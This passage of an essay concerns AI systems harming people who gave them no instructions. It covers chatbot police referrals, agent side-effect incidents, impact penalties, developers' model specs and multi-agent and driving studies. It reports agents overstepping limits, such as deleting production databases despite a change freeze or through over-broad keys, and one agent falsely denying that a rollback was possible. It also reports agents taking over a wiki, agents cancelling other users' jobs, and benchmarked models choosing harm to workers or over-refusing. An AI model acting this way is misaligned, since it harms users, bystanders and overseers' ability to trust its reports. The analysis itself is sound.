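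Nobody can know whether a report would have prevented the attack, which came months later. But some reports have clearly identified real danger. Park Ji-eun (2026), in the Korean news site iNews24, describes a 25-year-old man in Florida who repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend and planned where to wait for her. OpenAI reported this to the FBI, and the man later pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation.

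Other cases are less clear. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. He spent 54 days in custody before being released with an electronic tag. His lawyer says that he is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Those replies could matter a great deal if, for example, they showed that the conversation had begun as fiction.

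Anthropic also reports users. Constantin (2026), in *‘You are never truly anonymous’*, writes that deputies in Florida arrested a woman at home after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, writes that she faces a second-degree felony charge.

With just over 200 referrals in three months among hundreds of millions of users, the average user's chance of being reported is around one in a million or less. The risk is probably much higher for people who write violent fiction or describe violent thoughts during a mental illness. Some of them may stop confiding in a chatbot that would have urged them to get help. This would harm them and possibly others, but the harm would not appear in a count of referrals.

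Public pressure is also likely to lead companies to report more users to the police. An attack that a company could have warned the police about is widely publicized, while people whom the police question by mistake seldom want publicity. Rijo notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how many of its referrals led to arrests or charges, or how the total compares with earlier quarters. The company has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to including any of these figures. Without them, nobody outside the company can estimate how many harmless people the police visit for each dangerous one.

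## AI agents: damage to people who gave no instructions

When a chatbot's answer harms an outsider, a person has usually acted on that answer. An AI agent can cause harm without anyone taking that step, because it can run commands, send messages and spend money itself. The damage is often a side effect, a change the agent causes that was not part of its task.

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to get a failing program working by morning. The disk is full, so the agent deletes a folder of a colleague's recordings. To get help, it posts the error log, which contains patients' names, on a public forum. It emails 40 strangers who once had a similar problem. Then it starts 200 test runs on the department's shared computer cluster, which delays everyone else's work until the next day. The researcher is pleased because they see only that the program now runs.

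Every step helped with the task, so the agent did not need malice to do any of this. It had access to more than the task needed, and its goal did not account for other people's losses.

### Three incidents

In July 2025, the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent made by Replit. The agent deleted his live database even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin, the user, bore the loss. He later recovered the data with a rollback that the agent had wrongly told him was impossible, and Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

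The damage spread further in April 2026, when a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, whose software car-rental businesses use to run their operations. The agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test copy of the system when its login details failed to match. According to SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds*, it then used an access key with very broad permissions to send the deletion command to Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

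Unlike PocketOS, its car-rental customers had not chosen to use the agent, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* lists them among those it disrupted. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, trying to reconstruct records from payments, calendars and emails. Railway eventually restored the data, apparently in full, but this did not make up for the time the rental businesses had lost. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours.

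In the third incident, the victim had no connection with the agents. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI agents made to DseWiki, a German programming site, in May and June 2026. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the agents turned the site into a bulletin board for other AI agents. A volunteer undoing the edits one at a time, at ten seconds each, would need about 42 hours.

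Nobody noticed the edits until late August, whereas Lemkin and Crane found out quickly because they were using the agents that did the damage. Outsiders often have no reason to suspect an agent, so lists of known incidents probably undercount their losses.

### Penalising change

Researchers tried to prevent side effects long before agents could run a company's servers. The usual approach subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward:

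adjusted reward = task reward − λ × d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world after the agent acts, b is a baseline state, d measures how different they are, and λ sets how much the difference matters. Suppose deleting the colleague's folder gives a task reward of 10 and a difference of 4, while clearing out temporary files is slower and gives a reward of 8 and a difference of 1. The agent deletes the folder if λ is below 2/3, clears the temporary files if λ is between 2/3 and 8, and does nothing if λ is above 8.

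If the baseline b is the state in which the agent started, the agent loses reward when other people change things, so it might stop a colleague from deleting her own files. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids this, but an agent that earned a reward for rescuing a file from deletion could then reduce its penalty by deleting the file itself. A "stepwise" baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, removes that incentive.

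In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed measuring change by relative reachability:

d = (1/N) × Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over N possible states x, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how easily the agent could reach x from b or from s. The penalty counts only states that are harder to reach from s than from b. An agent that moves a vase can move it back, so the penalty is small. If it breaks the vase, it can never again reach any state in which the vase is whole.

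Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli developed attainable utility preservation, which uses goals instead of states. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, which can be random. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each goal after acting and after doing nothing. The penalty is the total difference, counting gains as well as losses. An agent that picked up an administrator's password would therefore receive a penalty, because the password would help it achieve almost any goal.

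Both methods worked in small simulated worlds, but they measure only what the agent itself could still do. If the agent moved the colleague's recordings to a folder that only it could open, the colleague would lose them all, but the penalty would be close to zero because the agent could still reach all the same states. The methods also don't account for ownership. If the agent has to delete one of two similar folders, the penalty is the same whether it deletes the user's or a stranger's.

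Parand Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues addressed this in *Be Considerate* (2022). Their agent's reward includes an estimate of how well other people could achieve their own goals afterwards, allowing for uncertainty about what those goals are. In simplified form:

adjusted reward = task reward + Σ wᵢ × Vᵢ(s)

Vᵢ(s) is how well person i can expect to do from state s, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Moving the recordings now reduces the reward, because the colleague can no longer use them. Changing the weights in simple grid worlds produced agents that ranged from self-centred to selfless.

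Somebody must still decide how much weight each person's loss gets. Suppose deleting the user's drafts would reduce the user's prospects by 3, and deleting the colleague's recordings would reduce hers by 5. With equal weights, the agent deletes the drafts. If her weight is less than 0.6 of the user's, it deletes the recordings. The method makes this choice of weights visible, as a car's planner does. It also needs a list of the people affected and some idea of what they want, which is easy to provide in a grid world but very hard on the internet.

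### A check that the user pays for

Today's commercial agents rely more on permissions and confirmations than on calculated penalties, but whether a confirmation is worthwhile also depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose that confirming an action takes $0.50 worth of the user's time, and that one action in 1,000 would otherwise cost an outsider $5,000. If confirmation always prevents the damage, it avoids an expected loss of $5 per action, ten times its cost, but the user bears that whole cost and gains nothing.

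| Average cost per action | User | Outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confirmations | $0 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Confirm every action | $0.50 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Confirm the riskiest 5% of actions | $0.025 | $0.25 | $0.275 |

The last row assumes that software can pick out a risky 5% of actions that includes 95% of the harmful ones. This gives the lowest total, although the outsider would still prefer a confirmation every time.

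A user would spend $0.50 to avoid a $5 loss if their own files were at risk. But if the files belong to a stranger, the user has a reason to choose whichever agent asks less often, and companies competing for users have a reason to sell such an agent. The user's incentive changes only if they expect to pay more than 10% of the stranger's loss. One purpose of compensation rules is to create that expectation.

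A confirmation protects the outsider only if the user would say no. A user who sees "Delete 50 GB of old recordings?" may not know whose recordings they are, and one who has approved 200 harmless actions may stop reading the questions. Even so, with these figures, the confirmation would be worthwhile if it prevented more than a tenth of the damage.

Developers can reduce the burden on users by automating part of the check. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that have rules set by their users and a separate check before they act. An automatic check takes users almost no time, but users' rules will tend to reflect their own concerns.

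### Developers' written rules

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents describing how their models should treat people other than the user, and train the models to follow them. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) states that the company wants Claude to be helpful both to the people it works with and to society. Claude takes instructions only from Anthropic, operators and users, but it should also give weight to the interests of third parties, much as a good professional represents a client without harming or deceiving others on the client's behalf. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026, including faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation and care.

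| | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions that harm third parties | Weigh the benefits against how likely, severe and widespread the harm is, and whether those affected consented | Respect firm safety limits, account for foreseeable consequences and attend to the circumstances of those affected |
| Irreversible actions | Give extra weight to harm that nobody can undo, and take special care before destructive actions | Control side effects, and treat them as real even if the task looks like a test |
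| Asking first | Pause before a destructive action, but otherwise find ways to keep working | Check when instructions are unclear or the user might not endorse the request on reflection |

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises how OpenAI defines harm minimisation and care. The side-effects rule is older and already had a section in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), under which a model should behave like a conscientious employee, prefer reversible steps, and remember that asking too often wastes people's time. Both companies therefore recognise the trade-off in the confirmation example, but neither quantifies it.

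The October update also made the side-effects section easier to override. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that OpenAI moved the section from "root" level, which only OpenAI controls, to "user" level, which users can explicitly overrule. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though the advice he got from Claude Opus was that it made no practical difference because of what users could already do.

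The move makes sense for side effects that fall on the user. People who don't mind losing their own drafts should be able to tell an agent to stop asking about them. But a user has no right to waive a stranger's protection, and the stranger won't know it has been waived. OpenAI's firm limits and its rule about treating side effects as real still apply at root level, so there are limits to what a user can authorise. Strangers are still exposed to moderate harms, such as a deleted folder or a slow cluster, which are probably the most common.

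The two companies also differ over how far a model should act on its own view of what is good for others. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants its models to follow a chain of command instead of pursuing society's good independently. Anthropic relies more on Claude's values and judgment. A model that weighs everyone's interests may give outsiders more consideration, but they have to depend on its estimates, and an agent with a mistaken view of the public good could do considerable damage. A chain of command is more predictable but doesn't include outsiders.

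Publishing a rule does not ensure that models follow it. Anthropic had published its constitution about three months before Claude Opus 4.6 deleted PocketOS's data. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### One agent for each user

Both documents mostly concern a model serving one user or operator, but agents increasingly meet other people's agents. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when different people's agents draw on the same limited resource. Its 77 scenarios covered four settings: researchers sharing a budget for running AI jobs, programmers sharing a queue for releasing code, patients sharing a clinic's calendar, and groups sharing a food order or a booking.

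In each scenario, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each agent served one person, usually running each arrangement 20 times. The table shows how well both arrangements did when the team's agents could message each other.

| Setting and measure | Claude Opus 5, shared agent | Claude Opus 5, separate agents | Claude Sonnet 5, shared agent | Claude Sonnet 5, separate agents |
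|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job budget: share of the best possible value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue: share of the best possible value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

The clinic figures come from scenarios where the facts about each patient came in over several calls. In the fourth setting, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The shared agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the separate agents did.

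Some agents took what they could for their own users. When sharing the job budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average. Sonnet 5's agents did so 0.59 times, and Opus 5's never did. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. An operator who looked only at the total would see an improvement and miss the harm to the people whose jobs were stopped or shrunk.

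But much of the loss came from agents doing too little. As the teams sharing the job budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, when Opus 5's agents failed to fit in an urgent patient, they had most often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. This was considerate towards the patient with the routine appointment, but it delayed care for someone who could not wait.

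In the group bookings, agents often acted before reading their messages. The agent that completed the booking had received the special request in at least 94% of runs, but had read it before booking in only 47% to 67%. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings with a rule in the booking system that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, the agents honoured the request in 73% of the Opus 5 reruns, compared with 46% without it. The rule takes little effort to add, and because it is part of the shared system, no user can skip it to save time.

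The comparison may make the shared agent look better than it is. It received everyone's requests in one place, which people may not want if the requests include medical details, and whoever ran it would have power over all of them. Opus 5's separate agents did better than the shared agent when they had firm instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what other callers reported. They succeeded 95% of the time across all the clinic scenarios, compared with 84% for the shared agent, which did not get those instructions. The researchers also used an AI model to decide whether agents had consented to interference, and did not check its judgments against people's.

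### When no agent in the team takes responsibility

Agents can harm outsiders even when they all work for the same operator. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers on the same tasks. Each arrangement was run about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models.

In one task, the agents built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000 per patient. The researchers made these goals incompatible, so the agents had to favor either the hospital's budget or the patients, who had no say in the project. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Even software that made no mistakes could treat only 14 patients within the budget. Treating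 27, the fewest that would meet the 95% goal, would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

Teams chose the money more often than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software missed about 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28 than the single agent's, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves, or from how the team did on a different task.

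Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An agent assigned one module often never ran the whole program, so it never saw the missed patients. If it did, it was more likely to treat them as someone else's responsibility. Across all five models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. When the researchers controlled for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it, the difference shrank to about 4 points.

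That is good evidence for the explanation but not proof, because runs in which agents tried to fix the problem may have differed in other ways. The classifications of the agents' behaviour may also be biased, because the AI model that made them knew how each run had turned out. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. A group chat helped some models. Teams did best when one programmer was responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code, and the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing up the work. On the sepsis task, this combination raised the share of cases caught by 32 percentage points compared with an ordinary team, slightly more than using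 a single agent did. The same combination, with an ethics lead in place of the safety lead, worked best for teams writing consulting proposals with Opus 4.1.

A hospital that commissions its own team of agents can appoint a safety lead. Paliskara and colleagues point out that when agents belonging to different people share a workspace, there may be nobody who can appoint one. The workspace owner can still protect people who gave no instructions, for example by blocking a booking until an agent has read its messages, or by delaying deletions as Railway does.

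## How training settles whose harm counts

A booking rule or a delayed deletion limits the damage an agent can do, whatever it has learned. Where no such rule applies, how an agent treats outsiders depends mostly on its training, and the same is true of a car that learned to drive from examples. Developers can shape this behaviour with a reward, human behaviour for the system to copy, people's ratings of its output, or written principles. Each method lets different people decide whose harm counts, and with any of them the system can learn something that nobody chose.

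### Rewards

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives points for the results and changes its behaviour to earn more. Whoever sets the points decides whose harm counts. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained driving software in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes recorded by Waymo. The software earned 25 points for arriving, and lost 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Speed, progress and smoothness also affected the score.

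A car trained on those points alone could learn to drive dangerously. Suppose it must either stop for good, scoring nothing, or carry on with a probability p of hitting a pedestrian. Carrying on has an expected score of 25(1 − p) − 15p, which is positive until p reaches 62.5%. A real car could usually wait and then go, but the example shows that the effect of a penalty for hitting someone depends on the size of the competing rewards.

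Li and Okhrin therefore added a separate cost for risk, D, and a limit on it, η. Training seeks the best balance in

driving reward − λ × (D − η)

and raises λ when the cost is above the limit. So λ is the price of risk in units of driving reward, and no engineer sets it directly. Engineers choose the limit and decide whose risk goes into D. In the "selfish" version, only the risk to the car itself counted. The "ethical" version combined total risk, equality and worst harm, as Geisslinger and colleagues' planner does.

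The table shows average risk scores in 75 new scenes, with the strictest limit for the versions that had one.

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish cost, software without memory | 0.044 | 0.158 |
| Ethical cost, software without memory | 0.046 | 0.213 |

Even the selfish cost cut the risk to others by three-quarters, because a car that avoids collisions to reduce its own risk also protects the people it would have hit. The ethical cost reduced the risk further, but scores varied so much between scenes that the difference may not be reliable. In one scene, the reward-only car squeezed past a cyclist on a two-lane road full of oncoming traffic, while the car with the ethical cost stayed behind her.

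In the last two rows, where the software had no memory of earlier moments, the ethical cost produced more risk to others than the selfish one at all three limits the researchers tried. An engineer who read only the cost function would have expected the opposite. Training is difficult partly because risk is close to zero most of the time, so the software seldom meets the cases it most needs to learn from. Li and Okhrin's best version replayed dangerous moments more often during training.

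Leaving a group out of the reward has a more predictable effect. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) retrained three driving systems with no penalty for hitting pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists. One system, which had a hand-written reward for smooth driving, maximised its progress and largely ignored these road users.

### Copying human drivers

Software can also learn from recordings of people driving. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes the simplest method, behaviour cloning, which minimises

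(1/N) × Σ ℓ(π(sᵢ), aᵢ)

Here sᵢ is a recorded situation, aᵢ is what the driver did, π(sᵢ) is what the software would do, and ℓ measures the difference. The formula contains no weight for anyone's safety, so the recorded drivers have in effect chosen how risk is distributed, without knowing it.

Suppose drivers normally leave a cyclist 1.5 metres, but when a truck is coming the other way, seven out of ten move over and leave only 1 metre. If the loss ℓ is the squared difference between the software's distance and the driver's, the software does best by copying the average, which is 1.15 metres. It therefore learns to leave cyclists 35 centimetres less room whenever a truck approaches. The drivers moved over because they were afraid of the truck, but the software would do the same with nobody on board, and an engineer looking for a weight that favours the passengers would not find one.

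This prediction is based on how the method works, not on measurements. Imitation also passes on good habits. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) treats it as a way to give cars the social behaviour of human drivers, which includes waiting patiently behind a cyclist. Engineers could check for copied self-protection by measuring how much room the car leaves with and without a truck nearby.

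Recordings also contain few emergencies. Once a small error takes the software somewhere no recorded driver went, it has nothing to copy. *Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested seven systems that turn camera images directly into a driving path, which usually learn by imitation. When the researchers added pedestrians who behaved dangerously, the average driving score fell from 88.8 to 47.4. The systems still stayed on the drivable part of the road almost perfectly, but they hit more people. One system's score for avoiding collisions fell from 97.6 to 84.3. A careful human might also have hit some of these pedestrians, but the systems had clearly learned to follow the road better than to protect the people on it.

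### Ratings and votes

Developers who don't want to copy what people do can ask them what they approve of. Raters compare two outputs, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. It typically assigns each output a score r such that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The main system then trains to earn high scores. If 70% of raters prefer moving away from the truck to giving the cyclist more room, moving away scores 0.85 higher. A system that only maximises the score will move away from the truck every time, so the preference of the other 30% has no effect.

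*The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes this for driving, with a weight of 0.7 on the raters' preferences and 0.3 on safety rules. It calls the rules hard constraints, but the weighted sum lets preferences outweigh them. A rise of 4.3 in the raters' score offsets a safety penalty of 10. The design also includes a penalty of 100 for deliberately using pedestrians as obstacles, meant to prevent this under any weighting, but it is off by default.

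Raters also judge only what they can see. Someone comparing two reports from an agent will probably prefer the one that says the program now runs. The rater may never learn that a colleague's recordings are gone, and the colleague doesn't get to rate the reports.

An earlier paper, *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, proposed letting the public vote, drawing on answers to the Moral Machine. Software would learn each voter's preferences from past dilemmas and predict their preferences in a new one. A voting rule would then combine those preferences into one decision, as *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) explains. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) points out that Edmond Awad, who worked on both projects, had described the Moral Machine's original purpose as purely descriptive.

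The proposal is now mainly of historical interest, but the objection in the title of *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) still matters. Suppose 90 people only drive and 10 only cycle. Rule X gives each driver a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million and each cyclist 20 in a million. Rule Y gives each driver 2 in a million and each cyclist 5 in a million. If people vote for their own safety, X wins by 90 votes to 10, although it causes about a quarter more deaths than Y. This happens because a majority vote counts how many people prefer each rule without measuring how much each person stands to lose. Training on pooled ratings can have the same effect, and the raters may not know that their ratings work as votes.

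### Written principles

Anthropic and OpenAI also train their models on the documents that set out how to treat outsiders. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model rewrites its own answers to fit written principles, and a model also judges which of two answers fits them better. Whoever writes the document decides whose harm counts. Outsiders can read the document and object to it, which is an advantage over ratings. But the model learns an interpretation of the text, and the text may not mention everyone it should.

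In a small example from *DriveVLM-RL*, one of three systems took its reward from a model that compared camera images with a written goal about car accidents. Whoever wrote the goal presumably didn't mean to exclude cyclists, but the system had no other penalty for hitting people outside vehicles. It had about 608 such collisions during training, the most of the three.

### Trade-offs between lives

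Training can also leave a language model with preferences that no document mentions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for these by asking models which of two outcomes they preferred, such as saving some number of people in one country or a different number in another. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

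They then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x), choosing the values that best fitted

probability of choosing x over y = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ converts the gap between two outcomes into a probability. For each country, they fitted a curve showing how utility rises with the number of lives saved, N:

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

An exchange rate is the ratio of lives at which two countries' curves give the same utility. Suppose a is 1 for both countries, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. One Japanese life then has a utility of 2.3, and since ln(10) is about 2.3, it takes about ten American lives to match it. If a were 0.5 for both, it would take about a hundred. Because the curves are logarithmic, a modest difference in utility can produce a very large ratio of lives.

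GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American lives. They also ranked Pakistani lives above Chinese ones, and Chinese lives above American ones, although asking the model directly might produce a denial of any such preference. Probably no one at OpenAI intended this. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the preferences come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict human writing, because larger models' preferences resemble each other. If they are right, this is another case of imitation.

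To correct a model's unwanted preferences, researchers tried retraining it to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias. But they built the assembly from US census profiles, so its choices would be a poor guide to how a model should value lives in Japan or Nigeria.

### Do the exchange rates hold up?

The method's main weakness is that a model with no preference still has to choose. The Moral Machine had the same problem, since its visitors had to pick a victim. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that GPT-4o valued lives equally across countries when it could answer that it was indifferent. *Mind the Gap* (2026) found that when 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. But a neutral answer doesn't prove that a model has no preference,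 since it may have learned to give one whenever a question sounds controversial.

The wording is another problem. The prompt asks which of two "observations about the state of the world" the model would prefer. It doesn't say that choosing one group means the other dies, so a model could interpret this as asking which piece of news is better.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, retested the idea on five newer or smaller models. They asked the models to choose between 50 outcomes, either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order hardly changed, and saving a life generally ranked above receiving money. But for a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. The monetary value the models placed on a human life varied by a factor of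 1.89.

The rankings of lives in different regions were among the least stable, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 was fairly consistent on those and less consistent about itself. In a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in a video script and for none in the other contexts. Trhlik and colleagues calculated exchange rates as simple ratios of utilities, so their results don't directly test the figure of ten American lives, but they make it unlikely that any such figure is a fixed property of a model.

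Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the models' consistency in another way. If a model prefers one outcome to another, improving the preferred outcome shouldn't make the model less likely to choose it. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. GPT-5.4 got the whole sequence right only 41% of the time, or 59% when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54% and 74%. The test is strict, because one small dip in preference counts as a failure, but the results undermine the claim that larger models have more coherent values.

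In the newer *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, Arctotherium used a similar method to compare how models value lives by race and sex. Only one model, Grok 4 Fast, treated them roughly equally. That result has the same weaknesses as the original. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* covers more recent models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, but it measures their trust in people, companies and countries and their preferences about which of these gain influence, not whose lives they would save.

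### Dilemmas and conflicting goals

Driving dilemmas give similarly unstable results. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested open-weight models on choices from the Moral Machine, varying the wording and the order of the options. Several rankings predicted a model's choices better than one did, so a single list of whom a model would spare is misleading.

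*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested a more realistic conflict, between an operator's goal and other people's safety. For example, a model managing a farm has to choose between meeting its target for crop yields by a method that injures some workers and missing the target to protect them. The prompts add pressures a manager might face, such as competitors who already accept the harm. In a control set, the harmful option damages only cheap, replaceable objects such as furniture, so a sensible manager should choose it.

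| Model | Avoided harming people | Accepted damage to objects | Avoided harming people when told only the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 7% | 98% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks the safest, but it usually gave up the operator's goal to protect furniture as well as people. It seems to have learned to avoid any option that sounded harmful rather than to give people's safety the right weight. GPT-4o and Gemini put the operator's goal first much more often. When Simhi and colleagues asked the models which option was more harmful, their answers were close to people's, so the models could identify the harmful option but chose it anyway. Testing whether a model understands its developer's principles would miss this problem.

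The last column matters most for workers because an impatient operator could easily write something like the added instruction, "Make sure that you achieve your goal. Nothing else matters." With that instruction, Gemini almost stopped avoiding harm to people. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. The scenarios were also artificial, and the models could not propose a third option, as a good manager might.

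### From answers to behaviour

A preference that appears in a questionnaire may have no effect on a model's work. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) confirmed that seven models made consistent forced choices, including between lives of different nationalities. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. AI judges chose the work done for a model's preferred outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance. Telling the models to try harder improved their work, and the judges chose it 77% of the time.

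This is good evidence that the models weren't quietly working harder for the people they ranked highest. It is weaker evidence about decisions that directly harm someone, because writing an essay for someone differs from choosing whom to harm. In Srinivasan and colleagues' sepsis experiment, the same model protected patients much better when it worked alone than in a team, which suggests that such decisions depend heavily on how the work is organised.

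Forced choices are most informative when the model's job is to make them. If a hospital asks a language model which of two patients should go first, the model's choice is the behaviour being tested, and even a slight preference could decide who waits. But Trhlik and colleagues' results suggest that the preference may change with the task, so the hospital should test the model with its own forms and instructions, changing one detail about the patient at a time.

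## Measuring who is harmed in practice

Tests like these give some idea of whom a system will put at risk. Once it is in use, people can also count whom it harms. But total harm can fall while one group's risk rises. The invented fleet that moved closer to the kerb killed one fewer person a year overall, but three more cyclists. Human driving has a milder version of the problem. Streetsblog (2026) reports that deaths inside American cars are falling much faster than deaths outside them.

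### Positive risk balance

A driverless fleet has a "positive risk balance" if it causes less harm overall than human drivers would. A German government ethics commission proposed this standard in 2017 as a condition for licensing automated cars. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that the German car industry has since adopted the standard as its main guide to acceptable safety.

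Engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen think a positive risk balance is necessary but not enough, because it allows a fleet to transfer risk to vulnerable people. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths, but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. They also cite Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall.

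The school bus example is extreme but not absurd. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses in Austin. No child was injured, so the problem would not have appeared in a count of injuries.

Koopman and Widen want companies to minimise or eliminate risk transfer. For emergencies, they suggest that once a car predicts it will hurt someone, it should not take a path that would hurt anyone who wasn't already in danger. It could not swerve into a pedestrian to avoid a tree, even to save several passengers. The rule is easy to check, but it applies only in emergencies.

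The objection can lead to more deaths if people use it to keep a safer fleet off the road. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) argues that people die because we expect machines to be flawless while tolerating deaths caused by human drivers. If Goodall's fleet were the only alternative to human driving, rejecting it would save 100 pedestrians but kill 1,000 people in cars. Usually, though, the company can change the software, so a rise in pedestrian deaths is a strong reason to demand a redesign but a weaker reason to ban the cars in the meantime.

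Checking every group separately also creates false alarms. Suppose an auditor compares 20 groups whose risk hasn't changed, using a test that is wrong 5% of the time. If the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one group's risk will appear to have changed. Auditors should therefore choose the groups before they see the data.

A positive risk balance also depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. The average American car is old, and Americans drive in snow, on dangerous rural roads and sometimes drunk. In Pennsylvania, the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. A fleet that used only the safest roads could have a much lower death rate than the human average without driving any better than people do.

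Koopman and Widen describe a related problem they call a risk subsidy. Suppose, with invented figures, that average cars have 100 crashes over some distance and that new cars with automatic emergency braking have 80 with a person driving. If driving software raises this to 90, the automated cars are still safer than average, but only because of the braking, and they are more dangerous than the same cars driven by a person.

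### Robotaxi crashes by road user

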